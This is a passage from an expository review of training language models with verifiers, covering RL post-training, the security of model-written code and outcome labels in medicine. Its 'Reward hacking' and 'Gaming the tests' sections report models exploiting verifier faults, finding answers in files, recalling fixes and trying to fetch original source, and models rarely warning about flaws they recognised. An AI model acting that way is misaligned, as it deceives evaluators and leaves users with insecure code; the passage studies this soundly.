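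He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that models that practised one insertion or deletion in a data structure gained little on sequences of them, while models that practised sequences improved on both. In the hardest case the models were already almost perfect at single steps, so they had little left to gain in the way that Wang and colleagues describe. Practice with combinations can also transfer to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked mathematics problems, which raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%.

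Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught some models to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, some by working backwards, and some by working either way at random. All scored about 80% on easy problems. Reinforcement learning on harder problems produced no new strategies. The models taught one strategy levelled off at about 60% and 50%, while those taught both reached at least 95% by learning which strategy suited each problem.

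Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reached a different conclusion with a model whose entire training data they knew. The model was rewarded only for correct final answers, and it learned to combine several small steps into valid shortcuts. The same happened with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After training, it found compact solutions within 16 attempts that its starting version rarely found in 1,024. Fine-tuning on accepted answers improved results faster at first but then stalled, and it produced many invalid shortcuts.

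The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues would say that a model that gets better at chaining known steps has improved an old strategy, while Abdulsalam and colleagues call the resulting shortcut a new strategy. In both studies, the model had to learn those steps in earlier training.

Changing a few tokens can also produce most of the accuracy gained from training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Having the base model begin with "Alright", without any substitutions, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. With 256 attempts, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5%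 of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, so most of the accuracy gain did not require the full loss of variety.

Some newer training methods also improve results when the model gets many attempts at each question. *KARL* (2026) trained models to search for information. Training improved results at every number of attempts, and the trained model solved some questions that its predecessor had failed 16 times. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective and solved AIME problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version had solved. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore seems to come more from particular training methods than from verifiers in general.

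A model can exceed typical practice whichever side is right. A model that writes the overflow check three times in ten already has the ability, and it would surpass most of the programmers in its training data just by writing the check every time.

### Machine-checked proofs

A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, which gives mathematics a verifier as exact as the rules of Go. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. AlphaProof searched for proofs of a large collection of problems, Lean checked them, and the model learned from each proof that passed.

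People translated the problems of the 2024 Olympiad into Lean, and AlphaProof solved three of the six, including one that only five contestants solved. Some took it up to three days, far longer than the contestants had. During that time it trained on variations of the problems, which is another way to provide coverage when the original is too hard.

### Weak verifiers and their combination

Few tasks have a verifier as exact as Lean. Developers can reward code for passing security tests, medical advice for agreeing with recorded patient outcomes, and prose for meeting written criteria, but all of these verifiers make mistakes. DeepSeekMath notes that about 20% of the labels were wrong even in a carefully annotated collection of reasoning steps.

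Random verifier errors do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, at random. In the earlier example, the probability of the correct answer would still rise from 5% to 74%, compared with 89% for a perfect verifier. A verifier that always accepted the common mistake would leave it at 8%, even if the verifier made no other errors.

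Several weak verifiers can be better than one. If three verifiers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. But if one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority vote is right only 79% of the time, so it is better to use the first alone.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the generation-verification gap with weak verifiers*, introduced Weaver, a system that combines verifiers, both reward models and language models acting as judges, and weights each by its estimated accuracy. To reduce the need for correct labels, Weaver estimates these accuracies statistically from the verifiers' outputs. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers and Weaver choosing among them, the average score on reasoning and mathematics tests was 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 69.0% for GPT-4o.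 The researchers also trained a 400-million-parameter model on Weaver's scores to reduce the compute needed for checking.

Weaver selected finished answers and did not train the model that wrote them. Selection is a milder test because the model cannot adapt to the verifiers' weaknesses. Estimates of the verifiers' reliability based on their own outputs also have the limit that Li and Cai proved for supervisors. If every verifier rates the overflow check as unnecessary, their agreement makes them all look reliable.

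### Reward hacking

Training favors any answer that earns a high score, including answers that exploit a fault in the verifier. Scoring well without doing what the verifier was meant to measure is called *reward hacking*. For example, a program can pass a visible test by returning the one value the test checks for, and an agent trained with D-REX to play Q*bert collected almost unlimited points through a loophole.

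Hacking is most likely on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 0.01% of attempts and finds an exploit in 1%, and the verifier accepts both. With β = 0.2, one round of ideal training raises the exploit's share of attempts to about 60%. A second round, starting from the new model, raises it to about 99%, while correct solutions stay below 1%. A developer who looked only at the reward would see almost perfect results.

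Rewards for final answers also leave the reasoning unchecked. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested, among other things, whether another model could tell from the written reasoning alone which answer it supported. The results suggest that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that people can verify the reasoning or that the reasoning determines the answer. Yue and colleagues read a trained model's rare successes on school word problems and found that, for 2 of the 25 questions, none of the correct answers came with a valid solution.

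Developers can make it harder for a model to hack the verifier by testing with inputs the model was not trained on and by reading a sample of high-scoring answers. A function that returns a fixed value fails as soon as the expected value changes. But new tests expose a missing overflow check only if at least one of them uses an input large enough to cause an overflow.

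## Evidence from code

Insecure code usually works, so functional tests rarely reveal that it is insecure. Training a model to pass such tests does little to remove the insecure practices it learned from its data. Security is therefore a good place to look for typical practice that survives later training.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used coding assistants. About 40% of the programs it wrote were vulnerable (cited in Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, 2026). At the time, Copilot's model had been trained mainly to predict published code, so it probably reproduced much of what programmers commonly wrote.

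### How secure current models' code is

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. The models worked as coding agents, which can read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Each task described what the code had to do but did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and, separately, whether a known kind of attack succeeded against it.

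Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of solutions worked. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code on 25.1% of tasks, and the other five did so on 16.4% to 24.7%.

Every task behind these scores started from code in which programmers had left a vulnerability, so copying the original would score zero. On up to a quarter of the tasks, a model avoided a mistake that the original programmers had made. Because the tasks were selected this way and the researchers favoured the harder cases, the scores do not estimate how much everyday AI-written code is secure.

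Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was also one of the models tested, though it ranked in the middle. The *Agent Security League*, a ranking run by the security company Endor Labs, shows a similar gap, with top scores of 84.9% for working code and 24% for security.

The models often failed on the same tasks. At least one of the six solved 198 of the 450 tasks securely, but none did so on the other 252. Even picking the best of the six answers every time would leave insecure or broken code on 56% of the tasks.

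Models have improved over time, at least on short programs. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families, released between 2024 and 2026, on the same 119 tasks. In every family, the newest large model wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest one. But all of the newest large models still wrote some programs that worked but failed the security test, with shares ranging from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

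Veracode, which sells security products, reports less encouraging results in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), where security pass rates have stayed at about 55%. Santos de Moura and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they ran each program against an attack and released the code and results.

### Knowing about a flaw and writing it anyway

All seven models that Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested for *Broken by Default* wrote some code that lacked an overflow check. One of their prompts asked for a C function that reads n integers and returns them in newly allocated memory. Models typically requested the memory without first checking the size calculation for overflow.

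Blain and Noiseux gave each model 500 security-sensitive prompts, and their analyser flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 resulting programs. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation and 25% for cryptography. For 1,055 of the flaws, a mathematical solver found an input that would trigger the fault, such as a value of n that makes a 32-bit product wrap round.

The two researchers founded Cobalt AI, the security company behind the analyser, so they have an interest in high numbers. They also left out the strongest models of the time and tested cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Finding an input that triggers a flaw does not prove that an attacker could supply it. The solver also assumed 32-bit arithmetic, and on a 64-bit machine the same multiplication would normally not overflow. Still, when the researchers ran seven of the flawed programs with hostile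 inputs, six of the attacks worked.

On a smaller set of 50 prompts and five models, asking for secure code lowered the rate of flagged programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Memory allocation barely changed.

Blain and Noiseux then asked the models for a security review of 89 programs the models had written, all with proven flaws. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. Because all 89 were flawed, the test could not measure false alarms on safe code. But the result suggests that the models often had the knowledge to detect a flaw and did not use it when writing the code. If so, training could remove many flaws just by making the model apply the security knowledge it already has.

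Stronger models behave the same way. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested five such models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project at the site of a known memory fault and asked an agent to write the missing code. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check and one where it did not.

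On average, the share of solutions that compiled and withstood the known attack was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

When the researchers asked three of the models whether their vulnerable solutions contained any bugs, the models named the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they pointed to similar vulnerable code in 76.5% of cases. Models can be wrong about their own behaviour, but the experiment supports this explanation because changing the nearby code changed the result. The models seldom volunteered a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its final message in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

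This imitation differs from the kind in training because the agent copies the practice of the project it is working on, even where training has taught it something better. It also copies good practice. In a separate experiment with web applications, secure neighbouring programs raised the share of correct and secure solutions by 4.4 percentage points on average, and insecure ones lowered it by 3.4.

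Asking for secure code helps current models more than it helped the models in *Broken by Default*. Wu, Ge and colleagues reran their benchmark with four models, adding one sentence that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The table shows the share of tasks with working and secure code.

| Model | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
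| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four, one sentence brought out a good deal of unused knowledge, but more than half of the tasks still failed. Missing knowledge probably explains some of these failures, because models also overlook flaws when reviewing is their only job. *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reports that when the data company Appen tested 21 frontier models, the best one missed nearly four in ten of 141 confirmed vulnerabilities.

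### Training with security rewards

If a model can recognise a security flaw but still writes it, rewarding secure code might train it to stop. It is difficult to find a verifier that reliably recognises insecure code and that a model can't satisfy by writing code that does nothing.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a second model to act as the verifier. They started from Qwen3 with eight billion parameters and trained it on public collections of vulnerable and repaired code. During reinforcement learning, which used GRPO, this reward model checked each program for the one weakness that the prompt was designed to provoke. The total reward was

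r = r_format + r_secure + r_length + r_secure × r_length × (1 + s)

Here r_secure is 2 if the verifier finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one, and r_format is 1 for correctly formatted output. The other terms compare the program with the one the model wrote before training. The structural similarity s runs from 0 to 1. The length term r_length is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer, −0.5 if it is somewhat more than 30% shorter, and −2 otherwise.

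Suppose a program has a similarity of 0.8 and an acceptable length. Its reward is 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6 if the verifier finds it secure and 2 if not. An empty program contains no vulnerability, but its reward is 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3.

The length rule can also penalize a good repair. If a three-line function gains a two-line overflow check, it grows by 67% and its reward falls to −3 or lower, while the unrepaired function would earn 2.

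The table shows averages over two security benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder with seven billion parameters. *SafeCoder* fine-tunes a model on secure code, and *ProSec* trains it on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. The last column counts a program's functional score only if the program is secure.

| Training | Secure programs | Functional score | Functional score, secure programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
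| None | 47.6 | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| SafeCoder (fine-tuning) | 43.7 | 40.4 | 20.2 |
| ProSec (preference pairs) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 20.5 |
| Vulnerability reward | 54.0 | 56.3 | 35.8 |

The reward improved security with almost no loss of function. The gain in the last column is 3.4 points, or about 10% of the original score. The two older methods made the code much less useful, and SafeCoder did not make it more secure on average. With CodeLlama, another seven-billion-parameter model, SafeCoder produced slightly more secure programs than the reward did, but again scored lower on the combined measure.

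On four sets of labelled code, the verifier detected 81% of the vulnerable programs, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. It checked only for the weakness named for each prompt. Its training labels came largely from flaws that programmers had already found and fixed, so they would not include flaws that nobody had recognised.

This training rewarded the model for writing code similar to the old program. It never ran the code to check that it worked, so the model could be rewarded for keeping an ordinary bug.

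Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reward a model for the specific parts of a program that make it secure in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. Their method, *SRCode*, first fine-tunes a model to detect and repair vulnerabilities. In the reinforcement learning that follows, a teacher model marks the tokens that implement a protection, and each of these receives a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds any vulnerability, it sets a penalty based on the number and severity of the flaws, and the method spreads this evenly over all the tokens. A general reward model adds its own score.

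In a 200-token function with an overflow check, 15 tokens might receive the bonus. If the check is missing, the penalty can't be assigned to particular tokens, so a penalty of −2 is spread evenly across the function, at −0.01 per token. The bonus can teach the model to write the check only if some of its attempts already contain one. It could also encourage redundant checks, since each adds tokens that might receive the bonus.

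The main experiment used the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the share of C and C++ tasks in one benchmark for which the code was both correct and secure.

| Training | Correct and secure |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning on SafeCoder's data | 19.2% |
| Fine-tuning on SRCode's data | 32.7% |
| The same, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with token rewards | 38.5% |

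The scores are consistent with a test of 52 tasks, in which case the whole gain would be five tasks. The model's Python score also rose, from 45.0% to 54.2%, and it gained about 13 points on each of two benchmarks that measure only security. Its general coding ability did not decline, with scores rising from 65.9% to 69.5% on HumanEval Pro and staying at 64.8% on MBPP Pro.

Fine-tuning on secure code can therefore help if the data is suitable, though it helped less than the full method. Both papers found that SafeCoder lowered the share of code that was both useful and secure, but each compared it with its own method. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that SRCode depends on the teacher's knowledge of security.

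Static analysers search code for known dangerous patterns without running it, and they would take fewer resources to use as verifiers. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) used one called Bandit, which checks Python. The reward was 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security, with partial credit for programs that at least parsed, ran or printed something. The base model was DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters.

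The test had only 20 prompts. The share of valid Python rose from 45% after fine-tuning to 60% in the best version, which passed at least one test on one prompt where the fine-tuned model had passed none. Bandit flagged no programs from any version, so the security term had no measurable effect. At least 40% of each version's programs were invalid Python, and these also counted as clean.

A lack of warnings from Bandit would be weak evidence of security even for working programs. Blain and Noiseux ran six analysis tools on 90 programs with proven flaws. Together the tools flagged two programs, both for a dangerous function unrelated to the proven flaws, and no tool reported an overflow in a memory request. A model trained to avoid warnings from these tools would lose no reward for leaving out the overflow check.

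All three projects trained small models, with at most seven billion parameters. They show that a reward can improve security without much loss of function, but they don't show how much it would improve the security of code from a frontier model.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

Working, secure code can still be poor. It may duplicate an existing function, or change ten files where one would do. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reject changes for such reasons even when every test passes.

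*FrontierCode*, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's central question as whether a maintainer would merge the change, meaning accept it into the project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent receives a project and one real issue to fix. Hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers are then used to grade the result. The rubric covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and the project's conventions.

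Models score much lower by this standard. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that relies on tests, and 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. Only part of the difference comes from FrontierCode's stricter grading, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and FrontierCode's are deliberately hard.

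Cognition released a new version, FrontierCode 2.0, in October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% on it for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in the company's comparison. Claude Fable 5's 29.3% is not directly comparable because it came from the earlier version. A score below 50% also does not show that the model is worse than the typical contributor, because maintainers reject many human changes too.

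Following a project's conventions is part of the maintainers' standard and usually good practice, and graders reward it, but it can work against security. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the existing structure and style, the gap between results in secure and insecure surrounding code grew for all five models, to between 39 and 55 points. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code, or asking for secure code in general terms, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. In the web application experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code. It seems to have made agents rely less on existing code in general, without making them much better at telling good examples from bad ones.

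### Gaming the tests

Some high scores do not reflect the ability a test is meant to measure. Compagna, at Endor Labs, found two causes while checking results for the company's ranking, including strong early scores for Claude Opus 4.8. Agents found answers left in their working files, and they reproduced the project's published fix from memory (Compagna, 2026, *Recall not reasoning*). After corrections, the agents were still good at making code work but much worse at making it secure.

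A badly built test can pass code that is still vulnerable. Wu, Ge and colleagues found that many of the existing security tests for their tasks inspected the text of the code, so a solution could sometimes pass by including particular comments. They had experts rewrite the tests to attack the running program. To check the new tests, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that it failed.

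Agents also try to look up the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in half of its attempts at Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, while the other models did so in at most 3.5% of theirs. None of them succeeded, because the researchers had switched off network access.

Memorization can lower a model's score as well as raise it. Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model on Wu, Ge and colleagues' benchmark and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including the vulnerability. A model can look more careful than it is by recalling the repaired version, or repeat a particular programmer's mistake by recalling the earlier one. Neither result is strong evidence of how the model would handle a new problem.

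### Habits that models have dropped and kept

Few studies compare models with human programmers on the same tasks. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, Rashidi (2026) collected 117 answers from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and 411 programs by nine open-weight models. Rashidi then used simple text searches to look for good and bad security patterns.

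| Pattern | Stack Overflow answers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a strong password-hashing function | 17% | 100% |
| Keeps user input separate from the database command | 50% | 88% |
| Verifies the signature on a login token | 65% | 95% |
| Runs a command through the system shell, which is risky with user input | 14% | 42% |
| Writes a secret directly into the code | 0% | 36% |

Models did far better than the human answers on passwords and databases, and worse on shell commands and secrets. Some rows include very few human answers, with six on password hashing and seven on shell commands. Some human answers also predate current advice. Model-written programs were generally more complete than the human snippets, which may partly explain the models' worse result on secrets, since a short fragment often needs no secret.

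The habits that models have dropped tend to have a well-known and convenient replacement. For example, many programs that check a login token's signature accept whichever signing method the token specifies, which can let an attacker forge a token. Across the 32 models that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, 73% of the working programs in Go and 71% of those in C had a flaw of this kind, but only 4% of those in Python. The Python library requires programmers to specify which method to accept before it will read a token, so almost everyone who uses it writes the safe version, and the models do too.

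Models still copy omissions that most programmers don't notice. Nearly every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested wrote users' messages into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Newer models were hardly better than older ones, and the language made no difference.

They also do badly where safety depends on a decision that nobody has written down. In Wu, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced working and secure code, compared with 2.4% where the program had to refuse requests to forbidden network addresses and 0.7% where it had to withhold private information. A model can see the need for a bounds check in the code it is writing, but the code doesn't show which data a stranger should be allowed to see. The security reminder hardly helped with the network and privacy tasks.

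The overflow check falls somewhere in between. The models in *Broken by Default* usually left out such protections. On Santos de Moura and colleagues' integer-overflow tasks, almost none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's working programs were insecure, but the insecure share for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the highest of any of the newest models.

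## Evidence from medicine

A missing overflow check shows up as soon as someone runs the program with a large enough n, but a medical decision may take years to show its effects, and nobody sees how the same patient would have fared after a different one. Developers can train medical models on three kinds of information, which sometimes disagree. The table shows what each contains in the bronchitis example.

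| Source of training data | Content |
|---|---|
| What doctors did | Frequent prescriptions of antibiotics |
| What guidelines advise | No antibiotics for otherwise healthy adults |
| What happened to patients | How long the cough lasted and who had side effects, with and without antibiotics |

Doctors' decisions reflect the errors that most doctors share. Guidelines correct many of these errors but keep any that the committee writing them shares. An *outcome label* records what happened to the patient afterwards, whatever anyone believed. In 1975, when specialists were still wrong about the cause of stomach ulcers, records of recurring ulcers would at least have shown that the usual treatment often failed.

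### Why copying decisions leaves out outcomes

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, explains the problem with the example of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Let X be a patient's characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, and T the decision whether to prescribe a statin. A *policy* π gives the probability of each decision for each kind of patient. If doctors follow the policy π₀, a model that imitates them looks for the policy that minimises the divergence

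KL(π, π₀)

The patient needs the policy that maximises the expected utility

E[U(T, X)]

where U takes account of heart attacks, strokes and side effects, and how much the patient minds each of them. U does not appear in the imitation objective.

Weisenthal imagines a community where doctors prescribe statins based on cholesterol levels alone. Suppose a 40-year-old has high cholesterol but only a 2% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, while a 65-year-old smoker has ordinary cholesterol and a 20% chance. If a statin cuts either risk by a quarter, it lowers the younger patient's risk by half a percentage point and the older patient's by five points. The doctors treat only the younger patient, and a model that imitates them perfectly does the same. A model trained on complete records would also learn to predict heart attacks recorded in later notes, but imitation would not train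 it to choose the treatments that prevent them.

Guidelines reflect outcomes indirectly, through the trials they are based on. A guideline might recommend a statin for anyone whose risk exceeds 10%. Weisenthal points out that a single cut-off can be wrong for an age group in which statins work less well, or for a patient who particularly dislikes the side effects.

Imitation still has some value in medicine, where departing from standard practice can cause problems. A developer can combine the two aims by maximising

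E[U(T, X)] − λ × d(π, π̂)

where π̂ is the imitated policy, d measures the distance between the policies, and λ sets the cost of departing from ordinary practice. Training against a verifier often uses a similar penalty. A doctor who advises against a statin that most colleagues would prescribe, because the patient wants to avoid side effects at all costs, has in effect set λ to zero.

### What medical models learn from

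Most medical models have learned little from treatment outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, compared the training data of 20 general-purpose medical models. Only four had learned from records that connect a patient's treatment with what happened next, such as recovery or death. All four were small models of electronic health records, which process sequences of medical events instead of language. The larger models had learned mostly from web pages, publications, guidelines and exam questions. Several had also learned from real patients' notes or scans, but these didn't pair treatments with their results.

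Tests of medical models have the same gap. A systematic review collected 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, 789 of them nominally about treatment. Kaul and Khurshid found that 702 of those 789 judged answers against guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that used real outcomes.

Kaul and Khurshid object to using doctors' opinions as the standard because agreement with doctors does not measure accuracy. In HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, GPT-4.1 grades answers against criteria that doctors wrote. OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. On 5,105 questions about whether an answer was free of factual errors, GPT-4.1 and two doctors all gave the same verdict 66.2% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid worked out two possibilities that fit these verdicts equally well.

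| If, whenever the three did not all agree, GPT-4.1 was | Accuracy of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy of the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| always wrong | 66.2% | 88% |
| always right | 100% | 78.5% |

Both rows assume that the unanimous verdicts were correct. If all three made the same error, the true accuracy could be even lower without reducing the level of agreement.

Doctors may also grade by a different standard than they use with patients. In a later version of the test, HealthBench Professional, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts and decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of real practice, doctors' agreement with guidelines was only 55% to 60%. Outdated knowledge explains some of this gap, but some may come from good judgement about individual patients. One study they cite found that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when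 treating their own families.

Kaul and Khurshid give the example of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. She was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can cause swelling, and furosemide to reduce the swelling. The furosemide had made her low potassium worse. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and lowered the furosemide, and she improved. OpenEvidence, an assistant that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide. Guidelines don't usually cover symptoms caused by an earlier prescription. Kaul and Khurshid chose the case to make their point, so it does not show how often this happens.

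They recommend training on long-term patient records and testing models on whether they can predict the results of completed randomised trials. They also discuss several objections:

- **Privacy.** Developers already train on sensitive patient data, and a model can learn treatment effects from groups without revealing individuals.
- **Poor records.** Kaul and Khurshid concede that most databases are not ready for large-scale training, and they expect the change to take years.
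- **Flawed trials.** Trials can be too small, enrol unusual patients, and reveal only average effects. Kaul and Khurshid answer that a model can take a trial's known design faults into account.
- **The need to follow guidelines.** They accept this as a practical requirement today but want AI to help improve the guidelines.

They did not train a model on outcomes to test their recommendation. Better evidence that outcome labels help comes from diagnosis.

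### Knee pain

Radiologists use a standard scale to grade knee arthritis from X-rays. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, which could mean the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021 Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295.

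The radiologists' grades of severity explained 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions explained 43%. The predictions also explained more of the gaps by income and education. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to come from something visible in the knee that the standard scale misses, and a network trained on radiologists' grades would not have learned to use it.

X-rays may also contain clues to who the patient is, such as marks left by a particular clinic's machine, and a network can use these to predict pain. Some of the 43% could come from such clues.

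According to slides on the study from the National Academies, using the network's severity scores instead of the radiologists' doubled the share of knees that qualified for surgery among Black patients in severe pain. The pain scores cannot show whether those patients would benefit from surgery. Such studies are uncommon, according to the same slides, because X-rays paired with patients' reports of pain are much harder to find than X-rays with radiologists' readings, which every hospital stores.

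Researchers have since trained models to predict how knee pain will change. The review *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction* describes one from 2022 that counted a knee as worse if its pain score rose by at least nine points in 48 months. Other researchers predicted the score itself or grouped patients by trend. Even with outcome labels, someone has to decide which outcome matters and how large a change counts.

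### Testing for heart attacks

Every patient in the knee study had a pain score, but in an emergency department, only the patients doctors choose to test have results. A model trained on those results may therefore be wrong about untested patients.

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019; final version 2022) dealt with this problem by following what happened to untested patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used records of 246,265 emergency visits to one large hospital. They trained a model on two thirds of the visits to predict whether a test would find a new blockage in the arteries of the heart, using only information available when the doctor decided whether to test. In the other third, they looked for patients whom doctors had tested despite a low predicted risk, or had not tested despite a high one.

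The study found both overtesting and undertesting. It estimated that 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life saved, although testing as a whole looked reasonable at $89,714. Many untested patients with a high predicted risk had serious heart problems within 30 days, at rates above the thresholds that guidelines use for heart attacks. A third of those events led to death.

Doctors might have had good reasons that were not in the records. For example, the main model did not use electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added them for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all the untested patients with the highest risk. The doctors therefore had useful information that the model lacked.

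For stronger evidence, the researchers compared patients who arrived during hospital shifts that test more patients with those who arrived during shifts that test fewer. A patient who arrives at a given hour on a given weekday meets one team or another more or less by chance, so the comparison resembles a randomised trial. Among patients with a high predicted risk, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of 32%. Across all patients, the difference was not statistically significant, because extra tests did little for those at low risk.

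The outcomes revealed that the doctors tended to make the same mistakes. They used a simpler model of risk than the one that best predicted test results, and they gave too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain.

### Why treatment is harder

Outcome labels are harder to use for treatment because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so a treatment that helps can still be associated with worse outcomes.

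| Cases | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Severe | 270 of 900 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, yet treated patients die about twice as often overall, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. A model that saw only treatments and deaths would learn to withhold a treatment that saves lives. This is called *confounding*, and severity is the *confounder*, a factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

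If the records include severity, the developer can correct for it. Weisenthal gives the standard formula

E[Y | do(T = t)] = E[E[Y | t, Z]]

where Y is the outcome, Z stands for all the confounders, and do(T = t) means that every patient gets treatment t. Half the patients here are mild cases, so treating everyone would give a death rate of 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. Treating nobody would give 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%.

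To evaluate a new policy π from old records, a developer can give each patient's outcome the weight

π(T|Z) / π₀(T|Z)

Each case's weight is the probability that the new policy would have made the same decision, divided by the probability that the doctors would make it. Evaluating a policy of treating everyone means counting each treated mild case ten times and each treated severe case 1.11 times, because doctors treated only 10% of mild cases but 90% of severe ones. The 5 deaths among treated mild cases then count as 50, and the 270 among treated severe cases count as 300. The total is 350 deaths among 2,000 patients, which is again 17.5%. A learning program can search for the policy with the best weighted result.

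Both calculations fail if the records leave out a confounder. For example, a doctor may treat a patient because they look pale and confused, but record neither sign. As Weisenthal explains, nobody can tell from the data alone that such a factor is missing. A randomised trial solves the problem by assigning treatment by chance, but doctors can't ethically randomise every decision.

A doctor's treatment changes the outcome that the model is supposed to learn from. Diagnosis largely avoids this difficulty, because a radiologist's grade does not change how much a knee hurts that day.

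### The AI Clinician

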